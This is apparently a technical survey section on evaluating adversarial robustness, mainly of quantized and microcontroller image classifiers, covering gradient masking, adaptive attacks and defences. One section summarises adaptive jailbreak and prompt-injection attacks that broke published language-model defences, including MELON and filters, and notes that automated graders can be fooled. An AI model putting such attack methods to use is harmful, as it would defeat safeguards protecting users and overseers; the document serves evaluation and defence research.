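White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so a black-box attack should never do better. If it does, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. On thermometer encoding, adversarial images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The k-winners-take-all model in the table easily meets this condition. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Random sampling is an even simpler check. If 100,000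 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that the gradient attack did not find, the gradient attack is not working.

Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows, and reach zero when the budget is unlimited. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace an image with any other, including one from another class. Even at 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of these the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can get at most 10% right. If measured accuracy is above 10% at this budget, the attack has failed. This test takes little compute and can be run without knowing how the defence works.

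The effect of the number of steps is harder to interpret. An iterated attack that does worse than a single-step attack is probably stuck. If accuracy is still falling when the run ends, as it was between 7 and 20 steps of PGD on the model of Mądry and colleagues, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy has levelled off, the attack may be finished or stuck. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations at almost any step size, often well below the best value that Auto-PGD reaches. To find out which has happened, the tester can change the loss function, the step size or the starting point. According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeating an attack from new starting points can by itself lower accuracy by 10% or more.

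Passing all these checks does not prove that the attack was adequate, as Popovic and colleagues warn in their work on defences that inject random noise into a network.

### Adaptive attacks and the record of broken defences

The fifth step takes the most work, and the history of the field is the main reason to do it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of new defences and new attacks that goes back more than a decade. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine conference defences. Seven relied on masked gradients, and of these only Defense-GAN partly withstood the new attacks. It replaces each image with the nearest one a generative model can produce, and it still classified 55% of images correctly. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms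 of adversarial training.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences and broke them all with existing techniques, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model or an ordinary adversarially trained one. A common mistake among developers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

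One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. The developers ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, and their black-box tests used adversarial images made on other models. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD and saw the loss fluctuate instead of rising. They concluded that the attack needed a smoother estimate of the gradient, so they averaged it over 20,000 random points around each image. Accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The 7.40% from Square Attack was for a different network with the same defence, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the tailored attack seems to have removed the little robustness that Square Attack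 left.

Another defence detected adversarial images by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores changed unusually. It caught standard attacks because some stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label, while others push the model to abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence's developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the rate against the final version of this attack was zero.

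In both cases the work began with the defence's paper and code, and a guess about why the existing attacks had failed. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence, including preprocessing, and starting with the simplest loss that tracks the attack's success. They add complexity only when a simple attack fails, since simple attacks are easier to diagnose. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that designing attacks can't be fully automated.

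These counts show that peer review and an adaptive evaluation by the developers are not enough to make a robustness figure safe to use as a reference. They are not failure rates for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and Athalye and colleagues covered one conference in one year.

### Language-model defences

Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. Most of them target either jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce content its developer forbids, or prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for usually testing such defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with generic attacks that use little computing power. They tested 12 published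 defences with attacks adapted to each. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported were mostly near zero.

Each attack repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and kept what worked. In one version a second language model proposed the prompts and learned from the scores, and in another it mutated the best prompts so far. Against two defences that change the wording around untrusted text, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks succeeded, but over 95% of the adapted ones did. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of the adapted attacks.

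MELON looks for injections by running the model a second time without the user's real request and checking whether it takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of this mechanism and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A tester who withholds the defence's design from the attacker is therefore measuring a different threat model from one who reveals it.

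Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans in all of them. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the group succeeded. Even so, an automated attack alone cannot establish the reference figure for a language-model defence. An automated grader also cannot reliably decide which attacks succeeded, because graders are models that an attack can fool. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand.

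The attackers in this study had ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken but not how much computing power a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, but that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

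### Rerunning, replicating and generalizing

People use "reproduced" to mean several things, which support different conclusions. Rerunning means using the developers' code and weights to get the same number, which shows that the files and setup are right. Replicating means testing the same claim independently, with a newly written attack or a newly trained model. The 30% result for thermometer encoding was a successful rerun followed by a failed replication. Generalizing means testing whether the finding holds in new conditions, such as another architecture, a larger budget or different data. RobustBench also examines this.

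Measuring a transfer gap tests whether a claim generalizes, so there is little point in starting if the claim has already failed replication. If an adaptive attack brings the reference model's robust accuracy close to zero, there is almost no robustness left for quantization to reduce, and the tester can stop and look for another defence.

Small differences from the published figure are normal and need no such response. AutoAttack uses random starting points, so its result depends slightly on the random seed. Croce and colleagues repeated it with four seeds on four models and found standard deviations of at most 0.018 percentage points. Software versions mattered more. Different releases of PyTorch and its image library changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16 points, or 8 images out of 5,000, probably because they resize images slightly differently. RobustBench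 now specifies exact versions of both.

A tester can measure the effect of seeds by repeating the attack on the same weights and images and recording the spread of results. To measure the effect of software, the tester can keep the weights, images and seed fixed and change one library at a time. Counting the images whose predicted label changes is better than comparing accuracies, because ten new errors and ten new correct answers cancel out. A tester who had to retrain the defence should train it several times, since repeating the attack on one trained model does not measure how much training varies. The number of test images also limits precision. If a rerun falls outside the combined range of these effects, the tester should look for a difference in the setup before blaming the defence.

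## Attacking a quantized classifier

Once the reference figure is sound, the quantized model needs an equally strong attack. Most standard attacks follow gradients, which rounding removes or distorts, so rerunning the same script on the INT8 model may overstate its robustness.

### What rounding does to gradients

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest 0.1. An activation of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and if a change to the image raises it to 0.44, the layer still outputs 0.4. The derivative is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, such as the one at 0.45. The chain rule computes the gradient at the image by multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, so a rounding layer that every signal must pass through makes the whole gradient zero.

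Rounding the weights does not cause this problem, because they stay constant while the attack changes the image. A network with 4-bit weights and floating-point activations still has ordinary gradients. Bernhard and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers with ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's output scores. When they quantized only the weights, at 1 to 4 bits, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0%, as it did at full precision. When they also quantized the activations, accuracy under ZOO was 83% at 2 bits, 76% at 3 bits and 73% at 4 bits.

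ZOO moves one pixel value slightly up and down and compares the results:

slope ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is a loss based on the model's scores, eᵢ picks out pixel value i, and h is a small constant. For the rounding layer above, with h = 0.0001, both readings usually fall on the same step and the estimate is zero. If they fall on either side of a jump, the estimate is 0.1/0.0002, or 500. Neither is close to 1, the slope of the staircase as a whole. A larger h gets closer. With h = 0.2, the readings around 0.43 are 0.2 and 0.6, which gives exactly 1.

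Bernhard and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates the slope by changing all the pixels at once and works better on noisy functions. It reduced the accuracy of the same 2-, 3- and 4-bit classifiers to 0%, so their apparent resistance to ZOO came from gradient masking.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding when it calculates the model's output, but ignores it when it calculates the gradient:

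∂Q(a)/∂a ≈ 1 if a is within the clipping range, and 0 otherwise

Developers already use the straight-through estimator in quantization-aware training, where rounding blocks the gradients of the weights just as it blocks the gradients of the input in an attack. An attack that uses the estimator combines the quantized model's true output with the slope the network would have without rounding. This is why the Carlini-Wagner attack worked on the low-bit classifiers of Bernhard and colleagues when ZOO did not.

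To use the estimator, the tester needs a simulation that rounds the same values with the same step sizes as the converted file. A simulation built from the training checkpoint with default settings may use different step sizes or round layers that the converter left in higher precision.

The estimator only approximates the gradient. When ZOO succeeded on the 2-bit classifier, its changes had an average ℓ2 size of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimator's gradient is less accurate. The comparison is weak, because ZOO may have succeeded only on images that were already close to a decision boundary, but it is still a reason not to rely on the estimator alone. The estimator also gives a zero gradient outside the clipping range. If the model clips many activations, the tester can set the slope to 1 there too and see whether the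 attack improves.

### Rescaling the scores

Even when gradients can pass through the rounding, cross-entropy loss may block them, as it did in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein rescaled. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied this in binary networks, where every weight is −1 or 1. They write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

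∇ₓL = β · (p(β) − y) · J, with p(β) = softmax(β · a)

The vector a holds the model's class scores, and softmax turns them into the probabilities p. The vector y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Jacobian J holds the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel value. The scale β is normally 1.

If the correct class scores 200 more than every other class, each of the others has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Then p equals y and the gradient is zero, however informative J is. Multiplying the scores by β = 0.03 shrinks the gap to 6 and gives each of the nine other classes a probability of about 0.24%, so the gradient is no longer zero.

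Making β too small also hurts, because it shrinks βJ and makes the probabilities nearly equal. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore choose β from the network itself. One method sets it to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, a measure of how strongly J amplifies changes to the image. It also limits β so that the correct class cannot have a probability above 1 − ρ:

β < −ln(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

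Here d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With ten classes and ρ = 0.01, the limit is about 6.8/γ. The other method searches for the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image. The two methods gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column uses the Jacobian method and one random start.

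| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

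None of these networks had a defence, yet under ordinary PGD one of them looked more robust than any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model mentioned so far. Using twenty random starts did not correct the error. Two of the usual signs of masking were present: extra steps did not help, and images made on the full-precision network worked better than direct PGD. But accuracy responded normally to a larger budget, so a tester who checked only that response would have missed the problem.

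AutoAttack's DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it solves part of the problem. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights, PGD with this loss also reduced accuracy to 0%. When the activations were binary too, accuracy was 4.57% under PGD with the DLR loss, 6.32% under Auto-PGD and 21.45% under Square Attack, compared with 0.03% under rescaled cross-entropy.

An arbitrary scale can weaken an attack. An adversarially trained full-precision network kept 48.73% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but 61.27% under PGD with the scale β fixed at 0.1. It is safest to try several scales and keep the lowest accuracy.

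These experiments used binary networks, and INT8 models may be less affected. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary ImageNet networks that kept the first and last layers in floating point and had scaling factors in each layer. An INT8 model also has scaling factors, and its scores are usually close to the original's. If its loss gives no gradient, the original's probably doesn't either, and the tester should rescale both. Rescaling cannot help where J is zero, so a model with rounded activations still needs the straight-through estimator.

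### An order of attacks

No single attack is reliable on every quantized model, so the tester should run several, starting with those that use the most information.

| Attack | What it requires | Why it can find what others miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient attack on the simulated model | Converted file and its step sizes | It targets errors that quantization introduced |
| Inputs made on the full-precision model and carried over | Original weights | Its gradients are exact |
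| Inputs made on a trained surrogate | Many queries that return labels | It has smooth gradients without the target's weights |
| Score-based search, such as Square Attack or SPSA | Output scores | It does not differentiate through the rounding |
| Label-only search, such as the Boundary attack | Labels | It does not depend on small changes in the scores |

Reusing the inputs made for the full-precision model takes almost no extra work, because the tester already has them from the reference test. The results also provide a check on the direct attack, which should do at least as much damage as the reused inputs.

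A surrogate is a model that the tester trains to copy the target's labels. It is most useful for measuring what an attacker without the weights could do. Attacks that search using the target's scores or labels need many queries per image, so the tester may have to settle for a few hundred images. The Boundary attack, for instance, starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

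Next, the tester saves each successful input in the format the device receives and runs it on the device. Some inputs will no longer fool the classifier, either because 8-bit storage erased small changes or because the runtime computes something differently than the simulation. If many fail, the simulation is probably wrong, and the tester should correct it and attack again. The tester should also run some score-based or label-only searches directly on the device, since an attack on the simulation cannot search for errors that only the device makes.

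Finally, the tester combines the results image by image, as AutoAttack does, counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose 430 of 1,000 images survive the direct attack and 460 survive the carried-over one, but only 370 survive both. Robust accuracy is then 37%, not the 43% from the direct attack alone. All attacks must be held to the same budget, ε. The Boundary attack minimizes the size of the change without a fixed limit, so its successes count only when the final change is within ε. The tester must attack the full-precision model just as thoroughly.

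### Classifiers on microcontrollers

TinyML means running models on microcontrollers, which have very little memory and power. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested three TinyML image classifiers in a format for TensorFlow Lite Micro, a runtime for these chips. Before adding any defence, they attacked the models at full precision and with 16-bit and 8-bit weights and activations. Their CIFAR-10 model had 88.3% clean accuracy at full precision and 87.5% at 8 bits. These are its accuracies (%) under some of the attacks.

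| Attack | Full precision | INT8, attacked directly | INT8, images carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA, label-only | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | – | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.0 | – | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |

The Boundary attack lowered the INT8 model's accuracy by 81 points, while ZOO did not lower it at all. ZOO had barely altered the images, since the average size of its changes was zero to two decimal places. A tester who ran only ZOO would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was immune. Costa and Pinto estimated the gradients separately and found that 70.2% of the entries were zero at full precision and 88.2% at 8 bits. ZOO and Square Attack both worked better against the INT8 model when they used images generated by attacking the full-precision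 model, which is further evidence of gradient masking.

Some of the carried-over attacks failed because their changes to the image were too small. DeepFool stops at the smallest change it can find that crosses a decision boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its reported distances imply an average change of about 0.27/255 per colour value. Storing the image in 8 bits erases any change below 0.5/255, so much of the perturbation disappears before it reaches the network. AutoAttack's average change was about 0.78/255, which rounds up to a full step. Input rounding is only part of the explanation, because the 16-bit model, with its much finer steps, also resisted DeepFool, with 46.1% accuracy. Inputs that have only just crossed one model's boundary may be on the correct side of another's. When Bernhard and colleagues made Carlini-Wagner push images further past the boundary, the attacks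 carried over better, though the changes were larger.

The Boundary attack needed changes with an average ℓ2 size of 1.38 on the INT8 model, compared with 0.19 at full precision. Costa and Pinto infer that quantization moves images further from the decision boundary and so makes the model more robust. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* also concludes that quantized networks offer some resistance because attacks on them need larger changes.

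The AutoAttack results contradict this explanation. AutoAttack's carried-over images had an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, which 8-bit rounding could raise to about 0.22 at most, and the INT8 model misclassified 90.2% of them. Most images therefore had adversarial versions much closer than those the Boundary attack found. The Boundary attack's larger distances mainly show that its search worked less well on the quantized model's stepped outputs. The largest change it made to any colour value in an image also averaged 0.08, or about 20/255, so many of its successes would exceed a budget of 8/255.

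Costa and Pinto did not run a gradient attack through the INT8 model's rounding. They argue that the straight-through estimator is unavailable for this format because the number of fractional bits varies between layers and even within a layer. The only practical option, they say, is to convert the model back to floating point, which amounts to carrying inputs over from a floating-point model. But their white-box attacker knows all the scaling factors, and a simulation can use a different step size for each set of values, so a direct attack seems possible. It might find adversarial images that the carried-over attacks missed.

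### Does the surrogate attack exploit the hardware?

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked similar models through a surrogate. Their attacker can feed images into a device and see only the predicted label. They sent 50,000 training images to the target and used the labels it returned to train a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. This surrogate agreed with the target on about 83% of images. They then ran PGD against the surrogate on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255, and fed the resulting images to the target. The INT8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%.

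This usefully measures what an attacker can do with labels alone. The queries would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the board, compared with an estimated 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack. But Huckelberry and colleagues also claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

Their full-precision results do not support that claim. The same attack reduced the full-precision model's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, a drop of 44.6 points. With 1,000 images, each accuracy under attack has a sampling error alone of about 3 points either way, so the difference between the two drops means little. On a model that detects whether a person is in the picture, PGD did slightly more damage at full precision (12.1 points) than at 8 bits (10.4). Huckelberry and colleagues also report that their adversarial CIFAR-10 images transferred equally well to the full-precision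 and quantized versions.

Their argument relies on how the surrogate attack ranks against other attacks. It beat the score-based attacks on the INT8 model, but most of them beat it at full precision. The ranking changed mainly because the score-based attacks were much weaker at 8 bits. The ℓ∞ Square Attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points at full precision and only 5.2 at 8 bits, while the surrogate attack's effect was about the same at both precisions. Masking explains this without assuming any special weakness in the hardware.

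The size of the surrogate's advantage is also uncertain. Huckelberry and colleagues took the other attacks' figures from Costa and Pinto, whose trained model had a different clean accuracy (87.5% instead of 85.3%). Their ℓ∞ Square Attack changed pixel values by about 0.01, while the surrogate attack could change them by up to 0.03. A fair comparison would run every attack on the same model, with the same images and budget. Huckelberry and colleagues also leave out Costa and Pinto's carried-over white-box attacks, which reduced the INT8 model's accuracy to 5.6% and 9.8%. An attacker who has the original weights may therefore be much more dangerous than one who has to train a surrogate.

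The gap is even larger for the person detector. Neither of Costa and Pinto's label-only attacks lowered its accuracy, at 8 bits or at full precision. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the simpler boundary between two classes defeats such attacks, and their own best result left the INT8 model at 73.4%. Yet carried-over AutoAttack images reduced Costa and Pinto's INT8 detector to 2.2%, so adversarial images were plentiful and the label-only attacks had failed to find them.

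### Brain-signal decoders and transfer efficiency

Rehman and Shafique (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *AERIAL*, comparing models under matched conditions. Their models decode EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They trained two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on data from nine people, with three random seeds each. They then made pruned versions, with the smallest weights set to zero, and simulated INT8 versions using both PTQ and QAT. None of the models had a defence. They attacked the models using PGD with 20 steps, five random starts and a budget of 0.005 on the standardized signal.

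To compare carried-over attacks with direct ones, Rehman and Shafique define transfer efficiency:

TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on carried-over inputs) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

The INT8 PTQ version of EEGNet had 57.42% clean accuracy. Adversarial inputs made on the full-precision model reduced accuracy to 22.78%, and a direct attack on the quantized model reduced it to 22.57%. Transfer efficiency was therefore (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 34.64 / 34.85 = 0.994, meaning the transferred inputs caused 99.4% as much accuracy loss as the direct attack.

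| EEGNet version | Clean accuracy (%) | Direct PGD (%) | TE from full precision | TE to full precision | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 | – | – | – |
| 50% pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| INT8, PTQ | 57.42 | 22.57 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| INT8, QAT | 57.45 | 22.52 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between each version's gradients and those of the full-precision model. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the signs matched 98.6% of the time for PTQ but 86.1% for the pruned model. Pruning therefore made attacks carry over less well without making the model harder to attack directly. ShallowConvNet showed the same pattern. A tester who used only inputs carried over from the full-precision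 model would have slightly overestimated the pruned model's robustness.

Pruning 70% of EEGNet's weights gave the highest accuracy under attack, 24.01%. But that model's clean accuracy was only 25.96%, about the same as guessing among four classes, so it had almost no accuracy above chance for an attack to remove.

A transfer efficiency well above 1 can also reveal masking, because it means that carried-over inputs reduce accuracy more than the direct attack does. For the ℓ∞ Square Attack on the INT8 model of Costa and Pinto, it is (87.5 − 29.9) / (87.5 − 82.3), or about 11. A value close to 1 is reassuring only if both attacks are strong, since two weak attacks can do equally little damage. The value also approaches 1 when both attacks have reduced accuracy as far as it will go. Rehman and Shafique checked that 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD gave the same result in a pilot, and that PGD was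 never weaker than FGSM. They reported no score-based or label-only attacks, which would have been a more independent check.

The high cosine similarity contrasts with Costa and Pinto's results. They found a similarity of 0.00 between full-precision and INT8 gradients on CIFAR-10 and the person detector, but 0.99 on a model that identifies coffee plant diseases. The 16-bit versions gave the same figures. A similarity of 0.00 means the gradients are at right angles, which is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack images carrying over almost perfectly. The full-precision model's estimated gradients were already 70% zeros, so the comparison may have included many gradients too small to have a meaningful direction. Before concluding that two models have unrelated gradients, a tester should check that the gradients aren't close to zero and repeat the measurement with rescaled scores.

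### From the simulation to the device

Rehman and Shafique also ran their PTQ models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, using NVIDIA's TensorRT runtime. For EEGNet, predictions on the device matched the simulation's on 97.42% of clean inputs and 97.84% of adversarial ones. For ShallowConvNet, the figures were 94.91% and 94.98%. EEGNet's accuracy under attack was 27.58% in the simulation and 27.78% on the device. These accuracies are for a single seed, so they differ from the three-seed averages above.

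The device ran only partly in INT8, because Rehman and Shafique let TensorRT use 32-bit arithmetic where necessary, and it did so for one of EEGNet's main layers. Converting between formats also took time, and the "INT8" EEGNet took 2.09 times as long as the full-precision version. An unexpected slowdown like this is a good reason to check which layers the runtime has quantized.

High agreement shows that the simulation models the device well on the inputs tested. It does not show how well the device would withstand a direct attack, because PGD optimized the adversarial inputs against the simulation. The two systems still disagreed on about 2% of inputs for EEGNet and 5% for ShallowConvNet, and an attacker with access to the device can search for more disagreements. To check for these, the tester can take each input that the simulation still classified correctly after the attack and run a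 score-based search on the device, starting from PGD's final version of the input and staying within the original perturbation budget. Any input that the device then misclassifies counts against the deployed model's robust accuracy.

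## Image-classifier defences after quantization

A strong attack shows how robust the quantized system is. Explaining why its defence held or failed also requires knowing what the defence relies on and whether rounding disturbs that.

| Family | What it relies on | How rounding can disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weights that keep the worst-case margin positive | Small shifts turn thin margins negative |
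| Smoothness constraints | Layers that do not enlarge a perturbation | Rounded weights can enlarge it slightly, and rounded activations add jumps |
| Input transformations | Removing the perturbation before classification | Very little, unless the transformation is itself a quantized network |
| Detectors | A score that separates clean inputs from altered ones | Scores shift, so the old threshold flags too many inputs or too few |
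| Random precision | An attacker who cannot predict the precision in use | Mild rounding leaves the versions too similar to confuse an attack |
| Device-specific weights | Differences between copies of a model | Coarse rounding can erase the differences |

### Error amplification

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that ordinary quantization made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and attributed this to error amplification. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to multiples of 0.25. The values 0.12 and 0.13 become 0 and 0.25, so a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.25, and later layers can enlarge it further. Rounding erases most differences this small. For example, 0.05 and 0.06 both become 0. If activations were spread evenly, one in 25 pairs that are 0.01 apart would round to different values, and the average difference would stay at 0.01. Rounding would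 concentrate the change in a few values, and an attacker can search for a perturbation that makes those few jumps do the most harm.

To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues compared a network's activations on clean images (A) with those on adversarial ones (A′):

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

In a CIFAR-10 classifier, rounding to 3 bits reduced the distance between the first layer's outputs for clean and perturbed images when the perturbation budget was small, but increased it when the budget exceeded about 3/255. In another network, this distance grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. A perturbation can therefore start out small enough for rounding to suppress, then grow until rounding amplifies it.

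Their remedy is to stop the layers from amplifying it. A function has Lipschitz constant k if the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the inputs. For a chain of layers φ₁ to φₗ, the constants multiply:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φₗ)

Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 could enlarge a perturbation about 3,300 times, whereas layers with constants of at most 1 cannot enlarge it at all. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. Computing singular values throughout training is too slow, so Defensive Quantization adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

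L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when every singular value equals 1, and β sets its strength.

This argument does not cover the rounding itself, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two values on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full step apart, however close they were. The penalty makes harmful jumps less likely but cannot rule them out. Rounding the weights after training can also push a layer's constant back above 1. If each of 20 layers rises to 1.05, the bound on the whole network rises to 2.65.

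Lin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, a single-step attack, with a budget of 8/255 and activations rounded to between 1 and 5 bits. The table shows accuracy (%), with β = 0.001 for Defensive Quantization.

| Network | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
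| Defensive Quantization, clean | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Defensive Quantization, FGSM | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

Quantizing the ordinary network to 5 bits reduced its clean accuracy by 0.1 points and its accuracy under FGSM by 9.1 points. Most of the improvement from Defensive Quantization came from the penalty, which added 9.8 points at full precision. Rounding added at most another 2.7 points.

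A stronger attack, 10 steps of PGD at the same budget, removed nearly all of this apparent robustness. The ordinary full-precision network had 1% accuracy under this attack, and a 1-bit network with Defensive Quantization had 4%. Lin and colleagues state that their method consistently improves robustness to adversarial images made on another model, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. PGD images made on a separate network left the ordinary classifier with 64% accuracy and the one with Defensive Quantization with 50%.

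The method did better when combined with PGD adversarial training, where it raised accuracy from 44% to 50% under direct PGD and from 83% to 86% on carried-over images. The gain may be real, but a gradient-free attack would be a valuable check on a network with 1-bit activations.

### Adversarial training followed by rounding

Costa and Pinto tested six defences on their microcontroller models, four of which change the training. PGD adversarial training is the standard method. Sinkhorn adversarial training uses a loss that pulls the network's internal representations of clean and adversarial images together. Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial images generated using other classifiers. Defensive distillation trains a second network to copy the first network's softened class probabilities. Costa and Pinto retrained each model at full precision, then applied PTQ at 16 and 8 bits.

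The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%). The attacks ran on the full-precision models, and the resulting images were then used to test the quantized models. The last column is the average ℓ2 size of the changes the Carlini-Wagner attack made to the images.

| Defence | Clean, INT8 | AutoAttack, INT16 | AutoAttack, INT8 | Carlini-Wagner, INT8 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.26 |
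| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 18.0 | 0.66 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 19.0 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 0.26 |

PGD and Sinkhorn adversarial training still worked after quantization, at least against these images. The Carlini-Wagner attack still fooled most of the quantized models, but only with changes about two and a half times as large. Ensemble adversarial training had almost no effect at any precision, although it is designed to resist transferred attacks.

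Defensive distillation looks strong under AutoAttack but useless under Carlini-Wagner. Masked gradients probably explain the difference, because distillation can inflate a network's scores until the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. DeepFool reduced the full-precision distilled model to 8.6% accuracy by changing images by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the undefended model. Adversarial images therefore still existed close to the originals, but AutoAttack apparently did not find them.

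The AutoAttack figures also come from a much easier test than usual. On the undefended model, AutoAttack's average change was about a tenth of the standard 8/255 budget, so the robust accuracy of 73.2% here is not comparable with the 44% that Croce and Hein measured for an adversarially trained model at 8/255.

Accuracy alone can mislead when an attack, such as DeepFool, has no fixed budget. On DeepFool's carried-over images, the undefended INT8 model had 78.4% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 43.4%. Costa and Pinto attribute this gap to the larger changes DeepFool needs to fool a robust model, which are more likely to survive rounding. The average change was 0.42 for the PGD-trained model, about five times the undefended figure, so adversarial training had made the attack harder despite the lower accuracy.

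Direct attacks on the INT8 models revealed little about their robustness. At full precision, the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack left the undefended model with 6.1% accuracy and the PGD-trained model with 66.0%. At 8 bits, the undefended model kept 82.3% accuracy and the PGD-trained model 79.0%, so the attack no longer separated the defended model from the undefended one. A test of a quantized defence therefore needs an undefended control, because if the control also appears robust, the attack is too weak to measure the defence.

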